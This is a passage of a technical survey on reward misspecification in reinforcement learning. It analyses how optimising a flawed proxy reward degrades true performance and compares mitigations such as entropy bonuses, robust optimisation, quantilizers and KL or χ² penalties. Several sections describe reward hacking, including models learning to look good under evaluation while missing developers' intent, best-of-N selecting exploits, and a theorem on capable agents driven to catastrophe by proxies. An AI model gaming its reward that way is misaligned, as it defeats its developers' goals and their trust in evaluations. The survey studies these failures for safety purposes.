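These abrupt falls differ somewhat from a bend in a training path. At a bend, one path through a fixed polytope changes direction, and the true return then declines gradually along the face. A larger network can represent policies that a smaller one cannot, so the set of available policies grows and may suddenly include a much better way to exploit the proxy. The experiments also provide little evidence about small errors, since replacing commute time with speed is a large change to the reward.

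### Findings since 2025

Later work has looked more closely at why a proxy that appears reliable can fail under pressure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Probability before optimisation | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
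| Exploit | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88, because the exploit is rare. The proxy scores the exploit only 0.02 above the good answer, but that is enough for best-of-N sampling to select the exploit whenever it appears. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. The average rises to 0.84 with N = 4, since the good answer usually beats the mediocre one. It falls to 0.81 with N = 10 and to 0.47 with N = 100, because at least one of the hundred answers is then very likely to be the exploit.

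*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models the proxy as the true goal plus a random error and examines the effect of selecting only the options with the highest proxy scores. The effect depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the outcome worsens from "weak Goodhart", where further selection becomes useless, to "strong Goodhart", where it lowers the expected value of the goal.

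In an experiment that resembles the weak case, *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. In geometric terms, the model moved at roughly a right angle to the true reward. The true reward had no peak at which to stop training, so the drop height would be near zero even though the training achieved almost nothing.

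The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how, in large models generally, the proxy agrees with quality at first but later diverges from it. According to the survey, the model then tends to learn to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted, and total collapse is rare.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and optimises a fixed proxy perfectly. Their proxies score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Their baseline is the best policy someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to suit it, with a far worse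 result. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two levels.

They prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any such proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and does better than the baseline, so the best level of optimisation again lies between none and the maximum. The argument depends on almost all possible outcomes being much worse than the baseline, which makes an agent pursuing the wrong target very likely to reach a bad one. The result is a theorem about a model of advanced agents, and they report no experiment showing how capable a real system would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

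## Methods that make the policy less sensitive

Early stopping limits how far training optimises the proxy reward, without changing the proxy. Other methods change the agent's objective so that a reward error alters the policy less or lowers the true return less. A method may achieve only the second, limiting the loss in return while still letting the policy change abruptly.

### A bonus for randomness

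Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and reaches its maximum, log k, if the policy picks evenly among k actions. Entropy regularisation adds α times the entropy of each choice to the reward, where α is the temperature. The best policy then gives every action some probability:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

The sum runs over all actions b. These Q-values include future entropy bonuses, so a "soft maximum", α log Σ exp(Q(s′,b)/α), replaces the ordinary maximum in the Bellman equation. A uniform reward error of ε still moves the Q-values by at most ε/(1 − γ), because the soft maximum is no more sensitive to changes in its entries than the ordinary one. Taking logarithms gives

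log π(a|s) = Q(s,a)/α − log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

The error moves each term on the right by at most ε/(α(1 − γ)), so the log probability of any action moves by at most 2ε/(α(1 − γ)).

Xu proves a matching limit of ε/(2α(1 − γ)) on the total variation distance between the old and new policies in every state. In the two-route example with α = 1, this limit is 0.03. The probability of going left falls from 0.525 under the true reward to 0.495 under the proxy, a drop almost equal to the limit. Without the bonus, it falls from 1 to 0.

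The logarithmic bound is more useful for rare actions. A total variation of 0.03 would allow an action's probability to rise from one in a million to 3 per cent. The logarithmic bound, 0.12 in this example, allows it to rise by only 13 per cent of its former value.

The agent pays for this stability by choosing almost at random even when the reward is right.

| Temperature α | Chance of left, true reward | Chance of left, proxy | True return, trained on true reward | True return, trained on proxy |
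|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9.90 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 10.00 | 9.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.450 | 9.97 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 9.95 | 9.95 |

The policy is continuous at every positive temperature α, but at α = 0.01 it changes so steeply that the change is practically a jump. The bonus reduces the return by at most α log k/(1 − γ), the largest total bonus an agent with k actions can collect. Suppose a designer with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.006 wants no state's policy to move by more than 0.1. Xu's bound then requires α = 0.3. With ten actions at every step, the possible loss is 6.9, which is large if the best return is 10.

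Xu calls the effect on a language model "blurring", since its answers become less decisive and it may give some probability to subtly flawed or invented content that scores almost as well as the best answer. Small shifts can also add up. Two policies that differ by 0.03 at each of 100 choices can make at least one different choice about 95 per cent of the time.

Continuity also does not correct a badly wrong reward. In the example of unnoticed damage, the two loops are equally good under the proxy, so the agent turns right half the time at every temperature and loses 4 on average.

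### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Reward-robust optimisation starts from a set U of plausible rewards instead of a single one. It looks for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable member of the set:

max over π of [ min over R̃ in U of J(π, R̃) ]

Researchers often describe this as a game in which an imaginary adversary picks the reward after seeing the policy. The agent's true return is guaranteed to be at least the value of the game only if the true reward belongs to U.

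The shape of U matters as much as its size. Suppose U contains every reward within a uniform error of 0.006 of the proxy. The adversary's best move against any policy is to lower every reward by 0.006. This lowers every policy's return by 0.06, so the robust policy is the proxy's optimal policy. It still goes right at the fork and still changes abruptly when two actions tie in value.

If the set instead limits the Euclidean size of the error, the adversary can reduce the return by the radius of the set times the length of the occupancy vector, which is shorter when the agent spreads its visits. The proxy at the fork has four errors of 0.006, so its Euclidean error is 0.012. With a set of that radius, the robust agent goes left 93 per cent of the time if the set is centred on the true reward and 43 per cent if it is centred on the proxy. The policy now changes continuously with the reward,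 but a large part of the change between the true reward and the proxy remains.

In the uniform case, the adversary uses its whole allowance to lower every reward equally, which is a form of potential shaping and so affects no decision. The guaranteed return falls by 0.06 for no benefit. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) shows that such redundancy is widespread, because any uncertainty set that includes all small changes to one of its rewards also contains shaped versions of that reward. The paper proposes keeping one reward from each group of rewards that differ only by shaping.

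They prove that this reduction leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, so in their theory the harmless differences don't make the exact robust solution more pessimistic. The proof assumes that the potential at the start is zero, so that shaping adds nothing to any return. This assumption excludes the equal reduction in the uniform case.

The assumption matters, for example, when an agent chooses once between two actions whose rewards can each be anywhere from 0 to 1. The worst case is 0 whatever the agent does, so the max-min objective gives it no reason to prefer either action. But only the difference between the two rewards affects which action is better. If we subtract their mean from both, always taking the same action can earn as little as −0.5, while a coin toss guarantees 0, so removing constants can change the robust policy.

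Liu and colleagues demonstrate harm in the search for the worst reward. In practice, the adversary estimates from samples which changes reduce the return, and sampling noise also pushes it in directions that make no difference. It may then stop at a reward that is not the worst. On a small grid where an agent had to reach the opposite corner, a persistent share of the ordinary adversary's updates went in such directions. With one representative per group, this share was close to zero, and training reached a substantially higher worst-case return.

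For larger problems, regularisation can replace the search for the worst-case reward function. Adding an entropy bonus with weight α is exactly equivalent to optimising for the worst case over a particular set of reward functions. For one choice between two actions, an adversary with a budget b can lower both rewards by b − α log 2, or lower one by almost b if it raises the other far enough. Randomising is a good defence because a policy that mixes the actions benefits from the raised reward. A penalty for departing from a reference policy corresponds to a similar set, weighted by that policy's probabilities.

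Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to find and remove the shaping part of the reward, and otherwise used a standard learning algorithm. Across eight simulated tasks, including walking robots and Atari games, average returns rose by 9 to 38 per cent with the entropy bonus and by 12 to 108 per cent with the reference penalty. The returns were measured under the original reward, so they show better training but not better worst-case performance.

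In a more direct test, they disturbed the reward of a walking robot during training so that moving backwards could also earn reward. The robot's true return was −188 with their method and −260 without it. When they added the removed shaping back in stages, the return fell at each stage, which supports their explanation. But returns of −188 and −260 are both close to complete failure, since the same two methods had earned about 3,400 and 2,900 with undisturbed rewards.

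Shaping doesn't change which policy is best under an entropy bonus, so removing the shaping would not help an ideal optimiser. The improvements must therefore come from easier learning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence proof relies on an assumption that neural networks do not satisfy, and that their method does not remove other harmless differences between reward functions, such as a change of scale.

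### Staying close to known behaviour

Designers often have a source of behaviour that is mediocre but acceptable, such as human demonstrations. A quantilizer uses this source as a reference policy. It ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and samples from them in the same proportions as the reference policy does.

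Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), uses the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, and which does not care whether it causes a crash, to illustrate the problem. The quantilizing agent of Everitt and colleagues is a special case of a quantilizer whose reference policy chooses evenly among all states.

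No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, ν. For any harm c(a) ≥ 0 that the proxy leaves out, this gives

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ν(a)c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same limit has a higher expected proxy reward.

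Suppose the reference policy at the fork waits one time in a thousand and otherwise goes left or right equally often. Its average true return is 9.94. Because of the faulty sensor, the proxy ranks waiting first, then left, then right.

| Fraction kept, q | Chance of waiting | Chance of left | Chance of right | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 49.95% | 49.95% | 9.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0 | 9.98 |
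| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 0 | 9.90 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate q improves on the reference policy, but a q of 0.1 is already worse than it. The best q depends on how common the harmful actions are, which the designer may not know.

Quantilising limits harm, but the policy can still change abruptly when the proxy reward changes slightly. If the reference policy chooses evenly between left and right and q is 0.5, a proxy error that reverses their ranking switches the agent completely from one route to the other. For q above 0.5, the probability of choosing either route can change by at most (1 − q)/q. This limit is about 11 percentage points at q = 0.9, but at that setting the agent does little more than imitate the reference policy.

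The bound weakens as tasks get longer if the agent quantilises each step separately. With q = 0.5, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to whole policies by adding a penalty to the reward, under an assumption about the independence of costs, and gives an efficient algorithm. *When to use quantilization* points out that ordinary demonstrated actions may also have complex effects much later. For fully general autonomous tasks with such effects, only imitation remains safe in theory.

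### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also start from a reference policy, but use how well the proxy tracks the true reward there. Subtract each reward's average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation. Call the results Z for the true reward and Ẑ for the proxy. If their correlation is r > 0, we can write

Ẑ = rZ + W

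where W is the error, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. A new policy may visit the places where W is large. How much it can gain from them depends on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between its occupancy measure and the reference policy's. This divergence is the average probability ratio that Huang and colleagues use to measure coverage, minus 1, with state-action pairs in place of answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of W under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

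gain in Z ≥ (1/r) · [gain in Ẑ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation must raise the true reward by at least 0.63 standard deviations. With χ² = 9, the lower limit is −0.34, so the policy may be worse than the reference. Maximising the proxy minus a multiple of √χ² therefore raises a lower limit on the true reward, but that limit may not be positive for any policy.

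This penalty concerns the policy's value, and the policy itself can still jump. If the reference policy at the fork goes left or right with equal probability, √χ² is |2p − 1|, where p is the chance of going left. The penalty and the proxy gain both grow in proportion to the distance of p from 0.5, so the best p stays at 0.5 until the proxy difference passes a threshold, then jumps to 0 or 1. Penalising χ² itself would make p change gradually.

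The usual penalty for language models is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) under the new policy π, where the reference π₀ is the original model. It compares the probabilities of actions rather than how often the agent reaches each state. Xu points out that when several policies tie under the proxy, this penalty selects the one closest to π₀.

In long tasks, however, small changes in actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a controller gave diabetic patients slightly less insulin than the reference policy did, because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Its individual actions looked similar, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a limit on how much true reward is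 lost.

Occupancy measures cannot be calculated directly in tasks of this size, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
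|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did better in all four tasks, although it recovered little of the available improvement in the pandemic task. A version based only on states scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than the action penalties. The figures overstate how well every method would do in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer without access to the true reward can't choose it that way. They found that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which would make a poor choice less harmful.

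When a language model gives a single reply, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters. Training with the χ² penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, and training with the KL penalty gave 16.81. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty gave 9.16. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to matter more as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

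### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the agent does something than the reference policy does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this is too slow to stop the agent from exploiting the proxy's errors if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

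Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Another policy behaves almost identically but produces rewards above t with probability 10/t, which raises its average proxy reward by at least about 10. As t grows, this gain requires such rewards less often, and the KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks.

| Threshold t | Old probability | New probability | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
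|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The same holds for any number larger than 10, so the proxy reward can be made arbitrarily high with almost no penalty. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably above the reference policy's when the KL divergence is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With a light tail such as e⁻ᵗ, the same change at t = 1,000 would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

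The χ² penalty stops this policy, but it too can fail if the proxy reward has infinite variance. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound does not cover that case because it divides by the proxy's standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues note that applying the KL penalty to occupancy measures instead of actions doesn't help.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist without assuming that the error is independent of the true reward. Their positive result does assume independence. It says that if the error and the true reward are also light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They also study an agent that keeps only outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors eventually bring the average true reward back to its starting level, while sufficiently light tails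 let it grow. Both of these results require independence, which they say real reward models seem to violate.

One test of whether light or heavy tails occur in practice used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. Starling's rewards for the written texts looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens did too, but Starling's were ambiguous.

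They also searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 13, so the KL penalty would easily prevent this.

The evidence is reassuring but limited. Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are also light-tailed but don't prove it, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The theorem also shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Capping the proxy reward rules out this kind of failure but may distort the goal. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

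### Rewards with diminishing returns

Part of the sensitivity comes from the linearity of the return, since a linear return always has an optimum at a corner of the polytope. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that starts between two squares. Its true reward is either 1 for each turn on the left square or 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns these probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent and cannot learn more. Its expected reward per turn is 0.501 on the left and 0.499 on the right, so it goes left and stays there forever. Shifting 0.2 percentage points of probability from left to right would make it stay on the right forever instead.

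Armstrong argues that pursuing only the likelier reward is not a mistake. Before anyone knew which reward would be considered more likely, even a person who cared only about the right square would accept this rule, because visiting both squares wastes turns in between. Armstrong suggests that the rule seems wrong to us because what we value usually has diminishing returns. For example, a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

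In a second version, the reward for another turn on a square is 1/(log n + 1), where n is the number of turns already spent there. Armstrong states that the robot then returns to both squares infinitely often, for any discount factor below 1 and any probabilities above zero. It may still divide its turns unevenly. If the robot is 90 per cent sure of the left reward, a first turn on the right becomes worthwhile only after roughly 3,000 turns on the left, ignoring discounting and walking time.

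A simpler concave objective shows the effect on sensitivity. If each reward is the square root of the share of time spent on its square, the robot should spend 50.2 per cent of its time on the left. Reversing the two probabilities lowers this to 49.8 per cent, whereas with linear rewards it would fall from 100 per cent to zero. If the true reward is linear, dividing the time gives the robot only about half the reward it could have earned by staying on the correct square. Worst-case optimisation over the two linear rewards also has a concave objective, and would divide the time equally.

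Diminishing returns help only with rewards that the robot considers possible. Armstrong regards this as the hardest condition to meet, because a learning method that favours simple explanations may give a complicated true reward very little probability or omit it. The rewards also need comparable scales, or the robot will mostly pursue whichever is easiest to increase.

Even with linear rewards, the best policy can be a compromise if one is available. In another of Armstrong's examples, a third square gives 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right. Its expected value is 0.60 per turn, so the robot goes there instead of the left square and gets at least 0.5 whichever reward is correct. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah points out that this assumes the robot can't learn more about the true reward. If it can, optimising either the most likely reward or the average reward from the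 outset is almost always worse.

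## How precise a reward program must be

An agent's rewards usually come from a reward program, the code or formula that computes them. Such a program can store its numbers with too few digits, or it can compute the wrong thing. The earlier bounds show how many digits are enough, and the number is small. They are much less useful when the program computes the wrong thing, because a one-character mistake can change every reward.

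### Counting the digits

Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the program rounds each one to b binary digits after the point, which makes it a multiple of 2⁻ᵇ. Rounding moves a reward by at most half that amount, so the uniform bound on regret becomes

regret ≤ 2⁻ᵇ/(1 − γ)

No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of that maximum, whatever the discount factor. Seven binary digits, or about two decimal places, keep the loss below 1 per cent of the maximum, since 2⁻⁷ is 1/128.

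That small fraction can still be most of what the agent is able to earn. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 0.003 on every step forever has a discounted total of 3. Rounding rewards to seven binary places turns 0.003 into zero, so the agent chooses a single reward of 1 instead.

Keeping exactly the same policy can take more digits. Half a rounding step must be smaller than the error that the action gap g is known to tolerate, which gives

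2⁻ᵇ < g(1 − γ)

In the two-route example the right side is 0.01, so seven digits are again enough. They round 0.99 to 127/128, which is still less than 1. Six digits also work, even though they don't meet the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. Five digits round 0.99 up to 32/32, so both routes have a reward of 1 and the agent may take either.

| Digits that guarantee | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
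|---|---|---|---|
| a loss below 1% of the maximum | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| the same policy, if g = 0.1 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| the same policy, if g = 0.001 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| the same policy, if g = 0.00001 | 20 | 24 | 27 |

An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, more than any entry in the table requires. Extra digits are also fairly cheap to compute with. According to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013), linear programming solves these problems in a number of arithmetic operations that grows only polynomially with the number of bits per reward and probability. (The same paper warns that the algorithms with this guarantee are impractical for most MDPs, whatever the number of digits.)

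The gap in value between actions can be small even when the rewards need very few digits. Suppose one loop gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and another gives 0, 1, 1, 0. A single digit represents every reward exactly, and both loops average 0.5 per step. The first loop has a higher value because its rewards arrive at slightly better times, but the difference is only (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²), which is 0.055 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.999. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a long sequence of such loops, whose differences in value all shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. If the agent maximises its average reward instead, whole-number rewards guarantee a minimum gap. In an environment with N states and no randomness, two loops with different averages differ by at least 1/N².

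Allowing only a few reward values can also make a suitable reward hard to find. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who knows the environment and wants a reward that ranks certain policies above others. Linear programming finds such a reward efficiently, whenever one exists, if rewards can be any real numbers, but the problem is NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1.

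Their proof turns a logic puzzle into the problem of finding a reward function that meets a designer's requirements. Each variable in the puzzle has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to either with equal probability. The designer requires this action to be better than a guaranteed reward of 0 and worse than a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. A clause such as "at least one of these three is true" becomes an action that leads to three of these states with equal probability and must be better than a guaranteed reward of 0. Any reward function that meets all the requirements gives a solution to the puzzle, and there is no known efficient way to solve puzzles of this kind.

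### Small edits and large changes

The length of an edit to a program is a poor guide to how much the reward changes. For example, a program for the fork might return 1.00 for the left route, 0.99 for the right and 0 for waiting.

| Edit | Largest change in reward | What the agent does | True return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 becomes 0.98 | 0.01 | goes left | 0 |
| "left" and "right" change places | 0.01 | goes right | 0.1 |
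| 0.99 becomes 9.9 | 8.91 | goes right | 0.1 |
| a minus sign appears before the result | 2.00 | waits forever | 10 |
| the program multiplies its result by 1,000 | 999 | goes left | 0 |

The minus sign is the shortest edit and by far the most expensive. It makes both routes worse than doing nothing.

A missing case is harder to notice than a wrong number. Suppose the designer forgets about waiting and writes "if the agent is on the left route, return 1.00; otherwise return 0.99". Waiting then earns 0.99 per step, which is wrong, but the agent still goes left. Another designer writes "if the agent is on the right route, return 0.99; otherwise return 1.00". The two programs give the same rewards on both routes, so testing those routes can't distinguish them. But in the second program, waiting ties with the left route, and if the agent breaks the tie by waiting, it loses all 10 units of return.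 With a default of 1.01, the mistake would be the same as the faulty sensor's in the third-route example.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) uses short, deliberate edits of this kind to test debugging tools. In one environment, an agent crosses a grid to collect small and large treasures. Changing the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5 makes it rational for the agent to stay near the small ones. Reward clipping, a common technique that caps large rewards during training, also removes the difference in reward between large and small treasures. Someone who adds that line of code may think of it as a technical setting rather than a change to the task.

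A small error in a reward matters most near a threshold where the optimal policy changes. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a tool for teaching reinforcement learning, students can edit the reward for falling into a pit. Above 7.774, the optimal policy is to go to the nearest pit. Raising the reward from 7.7 to 7.8 therefore changes where the agent should go, while raising it from 8 to 20 still leaves the pit as its goal. With a reward of 20, Q-learning found the pit-seeking policy in all ten runs.

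With a reward of 5, an agent can also learn to seek the pit even though the optimal policy avoids it. This is a training failure, in which the agent has learned a convenient shortcut. The agent's behavior alone doesn't show whether the reward or the training is at fault. To find out, the tool computes the optimal policy for the edited reward and compares it with what the agent learned, which is easy on a small grid but usually impossible in a large system.

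During training, it can matter which outputs a reward program scores wrongly, in ways that the optimal policy doesn't reveal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of a model's outputs according to their reward. Errors in scoring an output have a negligible effect if its proxy reward stays low or the initial model almost never produces it. An output with a mediocre reward can attract probability and delay progress for an arbitrarily long time, so a program that wrongly gives it a low score may speed up learning. The same error could be harmful if the mediocre output were the best one available.

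### A reversed sign

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) report a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They were training a language model to continue texts in ways that people rated highly, for example with positive sentiment, and introduced the bug while reorganising their code.

Reversing the sign of the total reward would usually have produced gibberish, because the reward included a KL penalty for departing from the original model, and the reversal would have rewarded the model for moving away from normal language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled for the penalty and only the human ratings stayed reversed. The model maximised −r − β·KL instead of r − β·KL, where r is the learned rating and β is the weight of the penalty.

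The result was fluent but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The instructions told human raters to give such text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggest letting any rater halt the training, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

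Computing the reward to more digits would not have helped, because the error did not make the ratings any less precise. It trained the model to produce what the instructions prohibited most strongly. The case also shows that a safeguard can make an error worse, since the KL penalty kept the text coherent and so made the reversed reward more effective. A very small change in the code can reverse the sign of a reward, which is a large error by any sensible measure of reward distance.

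### Does a shorter program help?

A simple reward might leave less room for mistakes. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This length depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts every length by at most a constant.

Given the environment, a short reward program always has an optimal policy with a short description, made up of the reward program, a planning algorithm and a rule for breaking ties. Only the reward program varies from task to task. With two actions in each of a thousand states, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ reward programs of at most 100 bits, so programs of that length can select only a tiny fraction of the policies.

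Conversely, any deterministic policy with a short description is optimal for some reward function with a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a reward of 1 for any action that agrees with a given policy and 0 for any other action, which makes following the policy optimal. The program for this reward consists of the policy's program plus a few instructions.

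Neither fact makes short programs robust. Under the agreement reward, departing from the policy once reduces the reward by exactly 1 and has no later effect, so the action gap is 1. With γ = 0.9, no uniform error below 0.05 can change the optimal policy, even if that policy is a random list of a thousand actions, which has no short description. The program for the fork needs only two constants, but an error just above 0.005 can change its optimal policy.

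A typing error may do less damage in a long reward program than in a short one. If the long program lists the preferred action for each of a thousand states, an error in one entry changes the preferred action only in that state. An error in a short formula that applies everywhere can affect all thousand states.

Armstrong and Mindermann studied how to infer what people want from what they do, when people do not always act rationally. A person who perfectly maximizes a reward R behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimizes −R. The second explanation takes only a few more symbols to write, so preferring simple explanations cannot rule it out. An agent that adopted −R as its goal would do about as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also remark that a reward function is usually a shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy. This is plausible when the environment changes,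 since "reach the exit" still makes sense in a new building while a list of turns does not. But that robustness does not protect against a mistake in the reward itself.

### Tasks without a reward

For some tasks no number of digits is enough, because no reward of the usual kind expresses them. Abel and colleagues consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. In a simple version of their main example, an agent chooses action 1 or 2 in state A, moves to state B, chooses again and stops. The task is to use each action once, in either order. Write J(1,2) for the return from choosing 1 and then 2. Whatever the rewards are,

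J(1,2) + J(2,1) = J(1,1) + J(2,2)

because each side contains the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones. If both are optimal, all four are.

The same problem arises for an agent that should keep moving in one direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A reward that makes both "always up" and "always right" optimal also makes policies that mix the two optimal. If the state recorded the previous move, the designer could reward repeating it. Abel and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that the states are already fixed, which is often, but not always, true in practice.

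Some tasks become possible under a looser standard. If the only unacceptable policy is to use action 2 twice, no reward makes the other three policies equally good and better than that one. But without discounting, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives those three policies returns of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable policy a return of 0.

Such tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried in small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

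*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that these results rest on counterexamples and derives exact conditions for three kinds of task: balancing several objectives, avoiding risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, suppose an agent must divide its time between two places so as to maximise the smaller share. An even split is better than staying in either place, but under a Markov reward its return is the average of the returns from staying in each, so it cannot exceed both.

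### Are human values fragile?

Writers on advanced AI have argued for years about whether a slightly wrong description of what people value would lead to a slightly worse future or a worthless one. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values have several dimensions, and that losing just one of certain dimensions would make the future worthless. For example, a mind with every human value except boredom, and so no wish for novelty, might replay one ideal experience forever. Another might enjoy the feeling of discovery without ever discovering anything. Yudkowsky also imagines an agent that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, though he is unsure whether such an agent is possible. He claims that more than one kind of error would make the future worthless, but not that every error would.

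In the boredom example, suppose an agent has 10,000 turns and 10,000 kinds of experience, and n turns spent on one kind are worth √n. Trying each kind once is worth 10,000. If the program omits the square root and rates one kind a tiny fraction higher than the rest, the agent spends every turn on that kind, which is worth √10,000 = 100. Leaving out one symbol loses 99 per cent of the value. But the reward error is large, because the program still gives a reward of about 1 for the hundredth repetition, which is worth only 0.05.

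The formal results therefore support Yudkowsky's premise that one omission can be enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem reaches a similar conclusion when an omitted attribute competes for resources and can fall far enough. The results do not support the stronger claim that any error is disastrous, which Yudkowsky does not make in the essay. They also leave open whether a powerful system would optimise one fixed goal, and whether what people care about satisfies the theorem's conditions.

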